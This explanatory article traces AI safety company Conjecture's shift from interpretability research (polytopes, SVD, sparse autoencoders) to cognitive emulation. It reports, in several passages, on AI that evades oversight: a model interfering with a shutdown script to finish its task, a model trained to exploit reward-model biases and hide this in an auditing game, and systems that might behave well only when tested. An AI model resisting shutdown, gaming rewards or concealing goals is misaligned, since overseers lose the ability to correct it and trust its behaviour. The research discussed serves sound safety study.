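# Conjecture's 2023 shift from interpretability to cognitive emulation

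## Conjecture and the problem of opaque networks

Conjecture, a London AI safety company founded in 2022, first studied what goes on inside neural networks, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and most other modern AI. On 25 February 2023 it announced a new main direction in a short proposal, *Cognitive Emulation*. It would try to build AI systems that solve problems by the kinds of steps humans use, so that people can follow and limit what the systems do. Two of its three founders had helped create some of the largest openly available language models. Their change of course bears on whether anyone can trust a trained network without knowing why it does what it does, a question every AI developer faces.

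### How training produces something nobody can read

A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its weights. In a language model, words go in as lists of numbers, the network multiplies and adds its way through layer after layer, and the result is a probability for every word that might come next. At the start the weights are random and the predictions are worthless. A training program then shows the network a passage of text, takes the probability *p* that the network gave to the word that really came next, and charges a penalty of −ln *p*, the cross-entropy loss. If *p* was 0.1 the loss is 2.3; at 0.5 it is 0.7; at 1 it is zero. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for each weight, meaning how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone changed a little, and the program moves every weight a small step downhill:

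*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *L* is the loss and *η* sets the step size. The process then repeats for each passage in an enormous body of text.

Nobody decides how the network should do its job at any point in this loop. Engineers choose the data, the loss and the layout of the layers, but the network's method is whatever arrangement of weights happened to lower the loss. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, has about 6 billion weights. Anyone can download them, but reading them reveals very little about how the model works, because no weight is labeled and each one takes part in many different computations.

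In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (2024), two of Conjecture's founders, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, describe neural networks as "grown", whereas ordinary software is "written". They compare a network to a human genome, which doctors can sequence in full but mostly cannot understand, apart from a few mutations with familiar effects. They are most troubled that AI developers can make a network more capable by adding data and computing power, without learning any more about how it works. By contrast, someone who builds a better aeroplane than anyone else's presumably understands aeroplanes better.

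Leahy and Alfour, who were by then promoting an alternative, were right that neural networks are opaque, in that people can observe their behaviour but do not understand the internal reasons for it. Their remark that nobody can look inside a network is too strong, since a whole research field is devoted to doing so. In its 2023 proposal, Conjecture used the capitalised word "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone knowing how, and applied it to most of modern machine learning and a good deal of human intuition.

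### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

Opacity matters partly because a network can behave well in training for the wrong reasons. Researchers use the term "inner alignment" for the problem of ensuring that a network learns the goals its trainers intended.

A network might be trained to steer a robot through mazes. Its trainers want it to reach the exit and reward it for doing so, but in every training maze a green lamp happens to hang over the exit. Training might produce a network that steers for exits, or it might just as well produce one that steers for green lamps. Both get the robot out every time and earn the full reward, so training won't correct the one that steers for lamps. If someone then moves the lamp, that network will skillfully steer the robot to the lamp instead of the exit.

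A network trained on mazes with a lamp over every exit might learn to head for the lamp instead of the exit. Testing it on a thousand more such mazes would not expose the fault. A maze with the lamp somewhere else would, but a tester would build one only after suspecting the lamp, and nobody has a list of all the cues like this that a network trained on much of the internet might rely on. Passing a test therefore shows that a network can handle cases of that sort, but not why it does. This problem is more serious for more capable systems, because a system able to recognise a test could behave well in it whatever its goals were. Conjecture noted in its proposal that people discovered many of GPT-3's capabilities only long after OpenAI had deployed it. Those were abilities, not hidden goals, but they give some idea of how much testing before release can miss.

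Leahy and Alfour illustrate the problem with a story about the Oracle database, from a former employee's post on the forum Hacker News. Its code had become so tangled that after changing a single line, engineers had to run millions of tests, which took days, and then repair the thousands that failed. They could still test one small part of the code by itself, which developers can't do with a network whose parts nobody has identified. Developers instead rely on "evals", which are sets of scored tasks, and a fix that raises one score often lowers another unpredictably. Evals do catch real faults, but they can't distinguish a network that seeks the lamp from one that seeks the exit unless the lamp has moved.

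### What interpretability hopes to add

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. With the maze robot, a researcher would trace the steering decision back through the layers to whatever it depends on, and would ideally discover the green lamp without having suspected it. The researcher would then switch off the part of the network that responds to green. If the robot could no longer find its way out, that would confirm that it had relied on the lamp.

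This sometimes succeeds. In his talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, described training a network only to achieve a good cross-entropy loss. The network learned an algorithm based on trigonometry that he had never specified, and he worked out what it was by studying the weights. Nanda concluded that mechanistic understanding is possible "at least in some contexts". He argued that people worried about safety should want more of it, because nobody can tell whether a model is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its makers intended, without understanding its cognition. He had once hoped that the field would reverse-engineer AI models completely, but in July 2025, when he was running Google DeepMind's interpretability team, he described it to the podcast host Rob Wiblin as one useful tool among many.

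### The company and its early research

Conjecture grew out of EleutherAI, an open-source community that Leahy and Sid Black co-founded in 2020. According to Conjecture's *Our Story*, EleutherAI's GPT-J and GPT-NeoX were the largest open-source language models of their time. Leahy, Black and Alfour founded Conjecture in March 2022 with five early employees. Endole's business-data page *Conjecture Ltd* dates the company's incorporation as a private limited company to 9 March.

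The founders made Conjecture a for-profit business with venture capital funding and products to sell. Conjecture (2022) explained in its 8 April announcement that this would let it raise money quickly and appeal to more investors, making it easier to choose ones who supported its mission and to promise its researchers years of secure work. The founders kept complete control.

In the same announcement, the company said it thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across most kinds of intellectual work, might come soon. It largely accepted the scaling hypothesis, which holds that networks keep growing more capable as developers add size, data and computing power, and it thought the first AGI would probably rest on existing machine-learning methods. If all this is right, people will one day have to trust an opaque network, and learning to read such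 networks is a sensible place to start. Leahy was confident at the time that this could work. He said it was completely wrong to see neural networks as uninterpretable black boxes, and that people who studied their insides closely found a great deal of structure.

Interpretability was one of Conjecture's three lines of research. The company wanted methods that would still work on models with many billions of weights, so it planned to spend less effort than others on "circuits", small groups of connected neurons that together do one identifiable job. It proposed, for instance, to find and edit the place where a language model stores a particular fact, or to train one language model to label the neurons of another. In its main publication of 2022, the team proposed analysing polytopes, a geometric unit, instead of single neurons.

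The conceptual work is best known for a post called "Simulators", which proposed thinking of models like GPT as simulators of many different text-producing processes, or "simulacra". Much earlier writing on alignment had instead pictured an agent with a goal. A network that can continue a text as a physicist or a swindler would may have no single aim for inner alignment to get right, and it may be more useful to ask which character a given text leads the network to simulate.

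The remaining line of research, epistemology, was about alignment research itself. Its researchers set out to map existing approaches, translate between them and recover ideas that others had dropped too early. In *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), Conjecture credited this group with clarifying much of the company's strategy.

### The secrecy policy

EleutherAI had given its models away, but Conjecture announced at its founding that it would keep its research private by default. On 29 July 2022 it published the rules its staff worked under as Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). The policy defined an infohazard as information that would bring AGI closer by making AI more capable, and did not cover facts that were merely embarrassing. Conjecture worried that someone studying a network's internals to make it safer might find a way to make it more capable, which anyone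 could use once it was published. Its examples of infohazards ranged from code that trains networks faster to the mere fact that the company was interested in a speed-up already in the literature, because its interest might draw other people's attention to the idea.

Under the policy, every project was secret, private or public. Only individuals on a written list could know about a secret project, while a private one was open to specified groups, such as the staff of another safety organisation. Any new project that could conceivably advance AI capabilities had to start as secret, and its members could tell colleagues only that they were working on something secret. Leahy, as coordinator, had access to everything. A private project could become public only if all its members agreed and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approved. Anyone who leaked on purpose, including the founders, would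 lose their job.

Conjecture justified its strict secrecy with arithmetic. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.99 to the power of 30, or 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. The calculation crudely assumes that people leak independently, but it explains why the company did not trust everyone on its staff with everything. Because of this secrecy, a gap in Conjecture's published interpretability work after 2022 would not prove that the work had stopped.

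### The order of events

- 9 March 2022: Conjecture incorporates. The public announcement follows on 8 April.
- Late summer 2022: the first ideas behind cognitive emulation take shape, as Leahy recalled in *2 Years* (2024).
- By November 2022: the interpretability team publishes its polytope paper.
- 23 November 2022: Conjecture publishes its retrospective, in which it judges that most of its efforts so far have made no meaningful progress on alignment.
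- 25 February 2023: Conjecture publishes the cognitive emulation proposal.
- March 2023: Leahy gives a talk at MIT on the obstacles to making AGI safe through mechanistic interpretability.
- 29 August 2023: he posts the talk online, under the title *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety*.
- 15 February 2024: Leahy writes that the company is now "all in on CoEm", its abbreviation for cognitive emulation.
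- 2 December 2024: Leahy and Alfour publish the roadmap, which recasts the programme as "cognitive software".
- March 2026: Leahy announces that Conjecture is drawing to a close.

Leahy recalls that the idea of cognitive emulation was forming before the retrospective came out, and in the retrospective Conjecture still promised a research agenda that included mechanistic interpretability. He made his public case against relying on interpretability only after the proposal had appeared. These details fit poorly with a simple sequence in which the interpretability research disappointed, the company admitted it, and a new plan followed.

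In the proposal, Conjecture called cognitive emulation its "new primary safety proposal", which leaves room for others, and did not announce that it was giving up interpretability. It asked for systems made of understandable parts and urged developers to learn all they could from existing models before building stronger ones. It named Chris Olah, whose work on reading networks had been a model for its own, among the people who had suggested similar ideas. It withheld most of the technical detail because, it said, other developers were racing to build AI as powerful and general as possible. No single document gives Conjecture's reasons for the change, so readers have to piece them together from the retrospective, the proposal, the talk and Leahy's interviews.

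## What Conjecture's interpretability research found

To explain a neural network by its internal computations, researchers have to divide it into parts they can understand one at a time. Many neurons have no single meaning, which makes them poor units for this. In late 2022, Conjecture's interpretability team published several attempts to find better ones. One of these, the sparse autoencoder, later became one of the most widely used tools in the field.

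### Neurons with several meanings

A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results, and passes on a number called its activation. If every neuron stood for one feature, meaning one property of the input, a researcher could label the neurons and use the labels to trace how the network reaches its output. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) gave examples of why this fails, showing that some neurons respond to several features. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Another, in the language model GPT2-medium, responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

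Researchers call this polysemanticity, and it is very common. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, but only 5,203 neurons, fewer than 2%, had an explanation that accounted for more than half of the variation in their activity. GPT-4's limitations may explain some of those failures, but probably not most of them.

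Suppose a researcher studying the maze robot finds a neuron that responds to green lamps and also to doorways. The researcher can't tell from its activity which of the two the robot is steering by. Switching the neuron off doesn't help either, because that removes both signals at once.

Researchers at Anthropic had proposed an explanation called superposition. A network may represent a feature as a direction, which is a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons. A layer of 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but it can fit far more if they overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, where one feature slightly activates others. The network can suppress much of this interference because many neurons output zero until their input passes a threshold. For example, if one neuron responds to cat ears and car wheels, and another to dog noses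 and car wheels, a later neuron whose threshold is passed only when both are active will respond to car wheels but not to cat ears or dog noses alone.

On this account, researchers should look for directions instead of neurons. Black and colleagues agreed that some directions have a clear meaning, but thought directions were an incomplete description because of the thresholds.

### From directions to regions

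The commonest kind of threshold is the ReLU, which replaces any negative number with zero. A network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output is enough to show its effect:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − 1)

*y* = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂

The first neuron is on when *x*₁ is above 0, and the second when *x*₂ is above 1. These two boundaries cut the plane of possible inputs into four regions. In each region, the network computes a single affine function, meaning it multiplies the inputs by fixed numbers and adds a constant.

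| Region | Neurons on | Formula for *y* |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ > 0 and *x*₂ > 1 | both | *x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + 2 |
| *x*₁ > 0 and *x*₂ ≤ 1 | first only | *x*₁ |
| *x*₁ ≤ 0 and *x*₂ > 1 | second only | −2*x*₂ + 2 |
| *x*₁ ≤ 0 and *x*₂ ≤ 1 | neither | 0 |

At the point (3, 2) both neurons are on, so *y* = 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. At (3, 0.5) only the first is on, and *y* = 3. Anyone who knows which neurons are on can use the formula instead of the network, and the formula gives the exact contribution of each input.

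The same holds for a ReLU network of any size, although the number of regions grows quickly. Every neuron adds a boundary, and the boundaries from later layers bend where they cross earlier ones. The regions are many-sided shapes called polytopes. Black and colleagues took this geometry from earlier theoretical work and proposed that researchers use it to interpret networks.

They named each polytope by its spline code, a string of ones and zeros that records which neurons are on. In the small network, (3, 2) has the code 11 and (3, 0.5) has the code 10. The codes of neighbouring polytopes differ by one digit, so their formulas are usually similar. They suggested that a feature might be a group of neighbouring polytopes in which the network treats inputs in much the same way.

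Polytopes also account for how far along a direction its meaning holds. Researchers who rely on directions would want to know this, but the directions themselves don't contain that information. In the small network, the point (1, 1) gives an output of 1. Tripling both inputs gives (3, 3), which lies in the same direction from the origin, but the output there is −1. If positive outputs meant "cat" and negative ones "dog", the direction would have changed its meaning because the longer vector had crossed into another region. Black and colleagues found the same effect in InceptionV1. When they scaled up a hidden layer's activations for a picture of a cougar, the network eventually labelled it a cheetah.

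### The polytope experiments

Black and colleagues derived three predictions from their proposal. One was that a direction with several meanings would pass through several regions with one meaning each. To look for such regions, they used a standard clustering program to group nearby activations from InceptionV1 and from GPT2-small. Most of the clusters had a single recognisable theme, such as one kind of animal, DNA sequences or a particular emotional state. Clustering worked even on the spline codes alone, which leave out the sizes of the activations. One cluster of codes contained words for groups of patients in medical trials.

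This was weaker support than it appears, because a network that handles similar inputs similarly will place them near each other whether or not polytopes are the right unit. A commenter on the paper pointed out that it would have been more surprising to find that a direction with several meanings could be divided along its length into stretches with one meaning each. In the team's closest attempt at this, they used a standard method to extract 64 directions from the fourth layer of GPT2-small. They expected that even these might change meaning from region to region, but most had one consistent meaning.

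They also predicted that boundaries would be denser between unlike things. For pairs of images in InceptionV1, they counted the neurons on which the two spline codes differed and divided by the distance between the activations. Pairs from different classes, such as a banana and a coffee cup, had more boundaries per unit of distance than pairs from the same class. The difference was small but very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶). It grew towards the output, where the network's features are more closely related to the image's class, and was absent in an untrained network. Training evidently places boundaries where they separate meanings, but only a small share of all the boundaries seem to do this.

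Their last prediction was that scaling an activation up or down would change the network's answer where it crossed many boundaries. This held only for scaling down, which took the activation through a dense shell of boundaries about halfway to the origin. Scaling up often changed the answer too, but in places where boundaries were sparse. The polytopes therefore marked the lower limit of the range in which a direction kept its meaning, but not the upper limit. Missing the upper limit is more worrying for safety than missing the lower one would be, because unusually large activations are one way for a network to move outside familiar conditions.

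Black and colleagues said they were not sure whether polytopes were worth the trouble. The polytope description is mathematically complete, but it doesn't divide into reusable parts. One reader asked how polytopes would help find what a set of sunny photographs have in common and apply it to a photograph of a duck. Black and colleagues replied that this was one of the main questions to settle before polytopes could be really useful.

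The number of regions is a further difficulty. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) counted them in a two-layer transformer, the type of network used for language models. A sample of 220,738 inputs fell into 67,313 regions in one layer and 145,834 in the other. With only about three inputs for every two regions in the latter, labelling the regions would be nearly as much work as labelling the inputs. Some researchers still find the geometry useful. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) uses it to explain a network's decisions, and *From Directions to Regions* (2026) applies local geometry to the activations of language models.

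### Nanda's objection

When the paper appeared, Neel Nanda raised a problem with applying it to transformers. In a GPT-2-style model, an operation called LayerNorm rescales the vector entering each layer to a standard length. Rescaling keeps the vector's direction, so it does no harm if features are directions, but if they are polytopes, it could move the vector from one to another. The amount of rescaling also depends on everything else the model is representing at that moment, so the model could hardly compensate. Nanda therefore thought that training should strongly favour meaningful directions.

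The authors replied that this sounded reasonable and that they had not thought much about LayerNorm. They added that a network could have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes. If every boundary passes through the origin, polytopes extend outwards forever and are effectively bundles of directions. For example, if the small network's second neuron becomes max(0, *x*₂), the outputs at (1, 1) and (3, 3) are −1 and −3, and the meaning stays the same at any length. The authors said polytopes would matter only for what a purely linear account could not explain.

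Nanda answered that his view did not require a linear network. He said directions can have meanings before and after a threshold, and the researcher's job is to explain how the network turns one set into the other. He pointed to a tiny arithmetic model whose trigonometric algorithm he had worked out, but he conceded in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers* that the techniques do not really carry over to other models. In the same list he mentioned a neuron in an image-and-text model that responds to Donald Trump at some strengths and to various things associated with him at others. He took this as weak evidence that ranges of activity, as well as directions, can carry meaning.

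*Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic* later worked through the argument for a single layer. LayerNorm sends (1, 1) and (3, 3) to the same point, so the layer processes them identically. But real activations combine many features, and adding a second feature turns the vector, which may push it over a boundary even though its length is fixed. The post's author accepted this when a reader raised it. Nanda's objection therefore resolves the problem of scale within a layer but not the problem of interference. Conjecture's researchers were not committed to polytopes here, and their *Re-Examining LayerNorm* called both theories unhelpful, or even harmful, for understanding what normalisation does.

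### Directions in the weights

Beren Millidge and Sid Black looked for directions in a language model's weights, which have the advantage of staying the same whatever the input. The weights of a layer form a table of numbers, or matrix. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard operation in linear algebra, rewrites any matrix *M* as a sum of simple pieces:

*M* = *s*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *s*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

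Each piece measures how much of the input lies along a direction *v*, multiplies that amount by the number *s*, and outputs the result along a direction *u*. The pieces are ordered from largest *s* to smallest, so the first few account for most of the output.

GPT-2's final step converts an internal vector into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Millidge and Black applied this step to the directions from the SVD and used the highest-scoring words to work out what each direction meant. In one part of GPT2-medium near the output, they found separate directions for writing, recordings, journals, and social media. By their count, 70–80% of the top 50 directions in the model's later layers were clearly interpretable. They found no such themes in matrices of random numbers.

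These percentages depended on a judgment about whether the words in a list belonged together. The researchers spent about six hours labelling 960 directions by hand, then had GPT-3 propose and check labels for three sizes of GPT-2. The share of interpretable directions rose from roughly 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in later ones. Millidge and Black warned that GPT-3 tended to assign meanings to directions that had none. The hand labels and GPT-3's labels also gave different results on whether smaller pieces were harder to interpret.

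They then edited the model by subtracting individual directions from its weights. Removing a "fire" direction from one component made the model less likely to say "fire" after a prompt that called for it, while removing the "ice" direction made "fire" more likely. But a single deletion rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, because other components did much the same job. Removing a dangerous ability this way would therefore require finding every component that contributes to it.

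Millidge and Black took their results as fairly strong evidence that transformers represent features as directions. Black had also been a lead author of the polytope paper, which had argued against this view a short time earlier. The two positions are partly compatible, because the components of a transformer communicate by adding vectors to a shared running total, which is a linear operation, while the thresholds sit inside the components. Millidge and Black also acknowledged that their method might miss anything the model represented nonlinearly.

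SVD is also more strictly limited, because its directions are always at right angles and it can't find more of them than the matrix has dimensions. If superposition is real, a layer holds more features than that, and they overlap. Researchers have nevertheless kept using the method. TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability, includes a tool for it, with a warning that results can vary from one computer to another. *Beyond Components*, presented at a conference in 2025, used singular directions to separate several computations within one component of a transformer. A 2026 paper, *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, recommends decomposing the weights as an alternative to sparse autoencoders that takes less compute.

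### Taking features out of superposition

In December 2022, Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Millidge, described a method that can find more features than a network has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite another network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* gives an example of what a researcher would hope to find, in which a language model outputs "prince" because its activity is 2 times a "royal" feature, plus 0.5 times "male", plus 3 times "young".

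The autoencoder takes in a vector of activations *x* and computes a list of coefficients *c*, one for each feature in its set, or dictionary. A ReLU keeps the coefficients from going below zero. It then multiplies each feature by its coefficient and adds up the results to get a copy of *x*. With the features as the columns of a matrix *D*, the copy is *Dc*, and training minimises this loss:

*L* = (1/*h*) ‖*x* − *Dc*‖² + (*α*/*J*) Σ |*c*ⱼ|

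Here *h* is the number of entries in *x* and *J* is the number of features in the dictionary. The first term penalises inaccurate copies. The second penalises every coefficient in use, with a strength set by *α*, so the autoencoder learns to leave out features that hardly improve the copy. With *α* at zero, it could copy *x* very well by mixing hundreds of meaningless features. Superposition is only possible because few features are present at a time, so penalising the use of many should lead the autoencoder towards the real ones.

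Nobody knows the real features of a language model, so the team first made artificial data with known features. These were 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space. The autoencoder received only sums of these features, each combining about five of them at random strengths between 0 and 1. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to appear together.

To score it, the researchers compared directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For each true feature *F*, they found the most similar feature in the dictionary, and then averaged over all *G* true features:

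MMCS = (1/*G*) Σ maxⱼ cos(*D*ⱼ, *F*)

The abbreviation stands for mean max cosine similarity. A score of 1 means that the dictionary contains every true feature.

With *α* between about 0.03 and 0.3, the autoencoder recovered nearly all of the true features. This surprised the researchers a little, because the loss only rewards accurate reconstructions that use few features. Dictionaries up to eight times too large worked almost as well, so the researchers didn't need to guess the number of features correctly. An independent team reproduced the result and released its code because Conjecture's was proprietary, according to *Replication: Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*.

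The method did much worse on a real language model, a six-layer transformer with 31 million weights that the team had trained on Wikipedia. Without true features to check against, the team compared dictionaries with one another, reasoning that any two that had found the true features should match, whereas wrong ones could differ in many ways. The similarity between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4. Even a dictionary of 102,400 features showed no sign of being too large, which might have meant that the model had 400 features for each of its 256 dimensions, or that the experiment had gone wrong. The team advised readers to take the figure with "a very heavy pinch of salt".

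Part of the trouble was that the artificial data had been too easy. It had only twice as many features as dimensions, and Sharkey agreed with critics that features in real networks interfere with one another much more strongly, which probably explained a lot of the mismatch. *Minor sparse coding update*, by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, describes another attempt, mainly from January and February 2023, on a very small language model. The results were much closer to those from the artificial data, and the team now suspected that a second cause of the mismatch was too little training of the earlier autoencoders. *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* estimated that one 64-neuron layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, of which about 600 were easy to label. One became active just after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr".

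Conjecture's researchers were getting their best results with the method in the weeks before the company announced cognitive emulation, so it is hard to argue that this line of work had failed by then. But in the December report they had estimated that extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training the models. If so, they wrote, the alternative was to build models without superposition, which looked "increasingly attractive". This is the clearest sign in the technical work of a move from interpreting networks towards building ones that are easier to interpret. It was still a modest step, because a model without superposition would learn its own methods in training, as other networks do.

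### What became of sparse autoencoders

Two groups took up the method in 2023, one under Sharkey's supervision and one at Anthropic. Anthropic's researchers trained autoencoders on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and extracted thousands of features that people could interpret. They used 8 billion data points, compared with about 15 million in Conjecture's Wikipedia experiment. In a later review of Conjecture's report, Sharkey guessed that it had sped up this line of research by between a few days and four months. He regretted publishing the figure of 100,000 features, which readers had taken too seriously despite the warnings.

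Sharkey also listed faults in the method. The penalty for using a feature makes the autoencoder underestimate how strongly that feature is present. A reader illustrated this with an autoencoder that has a single feature and must reproduce the number 2. If it outputs *g*, its loss is (2 − *g*)² + *g*, which is lowest at *g* = 1.5, so training pushes it to output 1.5 instead of 2. Sharkey was more worried that the features might not be the ones the network actually uses. An autoencoder finds patterns that are convenient for describing the network's activity, but it doesn't show how one feature leads to another.

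By 2025 sparse autoencoders were among the field's most popular tools, but the evidence about them was mixed. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) applied them to untrained transformers with random weights. The usual quality scores were broadly similar to those for trained transformers, across different model sizes and layers. Researchers had relied on such scores as evidence that an autoencoder had found something the network learned. If autoencoders score similarly on random networks, the scores may partly reflect patterns in the input text.

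In March 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported on using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe, a much simpler tool that learns a single direction from labelled examples, did better, particularly on kinds of prompt that its training examples had not covered. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it still saw some uses for them. A probe has the advantage in this task because people already know what they want to detect and can supply examples. With the maze robot, nobody has thought of the lamp, so a method that lists features without being told what to look for could still be the better choice. But the results so far give little assurance that the list would be complete, or that the robot would steer by a feature on it.

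None of Conjecture's experiments involved a network with a reason to hide something, although the company had published an essay in 2022 on the possibility of a capable AI defeating interpretability.

Research on building models that are easier to read has also advanced. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a 2026 conference paper, studies transformers in which most weights are zero. It tests whether people can understand individual weights across all of a model's training text, not just for one chosen behaviour.

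Sharkey has continued to work on the problem since leaving Conjecture. In 2023 he suggested replacing ReLU layers with bilinear ones, which multiply two weighted sums together and have no threshold, so that researchers can analyse the weights directly. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) took this approach and cited Millidge and Black's SVD work as a forerunner. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which Sharkey and Chughtai wrote with colleagues including researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, set out what the field had yet to solve. In the same year Sharkey and Braun published a method that splits up a network's weights instead of its activations, hoping to isolate the steps of its computation as well as the features it represents.

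## The reasons for doing less interpretability

Conjecture and Leahy made three public arguments for relying less on interpretability. In its November 2022 retrospective, the company judged that its research so far had little practical use. In his MIT talk four months later, Leahy argued that explaining a network would not explain enough about a future AGI, and that AI companies would mostly use interpretability findings to make their systems more powerful. Later research supports parts of each argument, but it also makes the case for studying networks much stronger than it was in 2023.

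### The test of usefulness

In the retrospective, Conjecture asked what its research had made possible. It thought the clearest sign of progress in interpretability was a new affordance, meaning something concrete that a research result lets people do for the first time. A method for deleting a dangerous ability from a network would count, but a better theory of what neurons represent would count only once someone used it for something.

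The polytope paper failed this test. Conjecture thought the paper might eventually bring affordances closer, but called its practical utility at the time "negligible" because it had no clear implications for how to interpret a network better. The company made a similar criticism of its essay on how a capable AI might defeat interpretability, which dealt with a conceptual problem rather than a technical one.

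Conjecture did not yet conclude from this verdict that it should leave the field, though it accepted the premises of an argument for doing so. The argument is that AGI may come soon, so safety research has to produce results faster than science normally does. Conjecture's interpretability research had not given anyone a new way to make networks safer, or even easier to interpret, so a company with limited money should spend it on something else. Conjecture instead planned to concentrate on one agenda that would combine mechanistic interpretability, epistemology, the study of language models and work on research tools. It judged its other work nearly as harshly. It reported that experienced alignment researchers had not found the "Simulators" post helpful, and that its epistemology work had mostly pointed at the hard problem without making progress on it.

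Eight months was a short trial, and during it the company was also hiring, building its computing infrastructure, running an incubator for independent researchers and raising money. It admitted that it had slowed its research by spending a few months making it easier for funders to follow, and that it had polished the polytope paper for too long. After switching to shorter experiments, the interpretability team had learned more in two months than in the previous six. The trial ended in November 2022, a month before the team's most influential work, the report on sparse autoencoders, came out. However, the mixed results since then make it doubtful that sparse autoencoders would have passed the test either.

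Google DeepMind's interpretability team later adopted a similar standard. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) wrote that they were disappointed by how little progress anyone had made towards fully reverse-engineering networks. They advised researchers to check their work against "proxy tasks", such as finding a hidden goal that someone has deliberately given a model. A commenter on the paper objected that nobody can foresee the uses of the most important discoveries. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years.

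The weight of this objection depends on how much time there is. Conjecture thought there was very little, and a theory that takes fifty years to become useful can't help with a danger five years away. But even on that view, judging research by its usefulness is only a reason to drop methods that don't work. Nanda's team responded by changing the kind of interpretability it did. It now recommends trying the simplest method first, and Nanda gave Wiblin an example. A model solving ten maths problems had interfered with a script that was going to shut it down. When Nanda's colleague read the model's written reasoning, it appeared that the model took the shutdown for an obstacle to finishing its task. The team told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, and it stopped resisting, so the researchers didn't have to look inside the network.

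An apparent affordance can also do less than it seems to. For example, one of Conjecture's early aims was to edit a single fact in a language model. Other researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it even gave train directions to Rome. But as Nanda explained to Wiblin, the edit seems to have added a new record so strong that it drowned out the old one. If a user mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model might answer "Rome". Nanda sees the same fault in methods that are supposed to make a model forget how to build bioweapons, because the knowledge is still there and someone with full control of the model can recover it quite easily.

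A more convincing affordance came in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described a tool that turns a language model's internal activity into English. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses a vector of activations *h* and then tries to rebuild it, but the compressed form is a short text instead of a list of coefficients. One copy of the language model, *V*, writes a description of the vector. Another copy, *R*, rebuilds the vector from the description alone. Training minimises the average of this loss over many vectors:

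*L* = ‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

If the description leaves out something important, the rebuilt vector will be less accurate, so training favours informative descriptions. The formula doesn't require them to be true or even readable. The team first trained *V* to write ordinary summaries because some runs without this step had produced garbled text that *R* could still use.

The Anthropic researchers used the tool on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or other languages. The tool's descriptions of the model's activity mentioned the foreign language long before the model began to write in it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. Conjecture had asked for this sort of result, in which reading a model's activity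 helps people find the cause of a fault.

### Searching for a hidden motive

The same researchers measured how much the tool helps in an auditing game, in which an auditor has to work out what is wrong with a model trained to misbehave. Their model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its trainers had given it invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. One of the supposed biases was a preference for recipes with chocolate, so the model put chocolate in its recipes. The auditor, an AI agent, won if it discovered that the model was exploiting known biases of reward models.

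According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with the new tool but no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Auditors without the tool won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

This is a large improvement, but the auditors still failed at least 85% of the time. If an auditor made ten independent attempts, the chance of succeeding at least once would be about 75% at a 13% success rate (1 − 0.87¹⁰) and about 26% at a 3% rate. But the auditor would then have ten reports, most of them wrong, and no answer key to show which one was right. Attempts with the same tool are also likely to fail for the same reason. For instance, when the researchers trained the tool on activity from a later layer, its descriptions still mentioned particular biases but no longer connected them with reward models.

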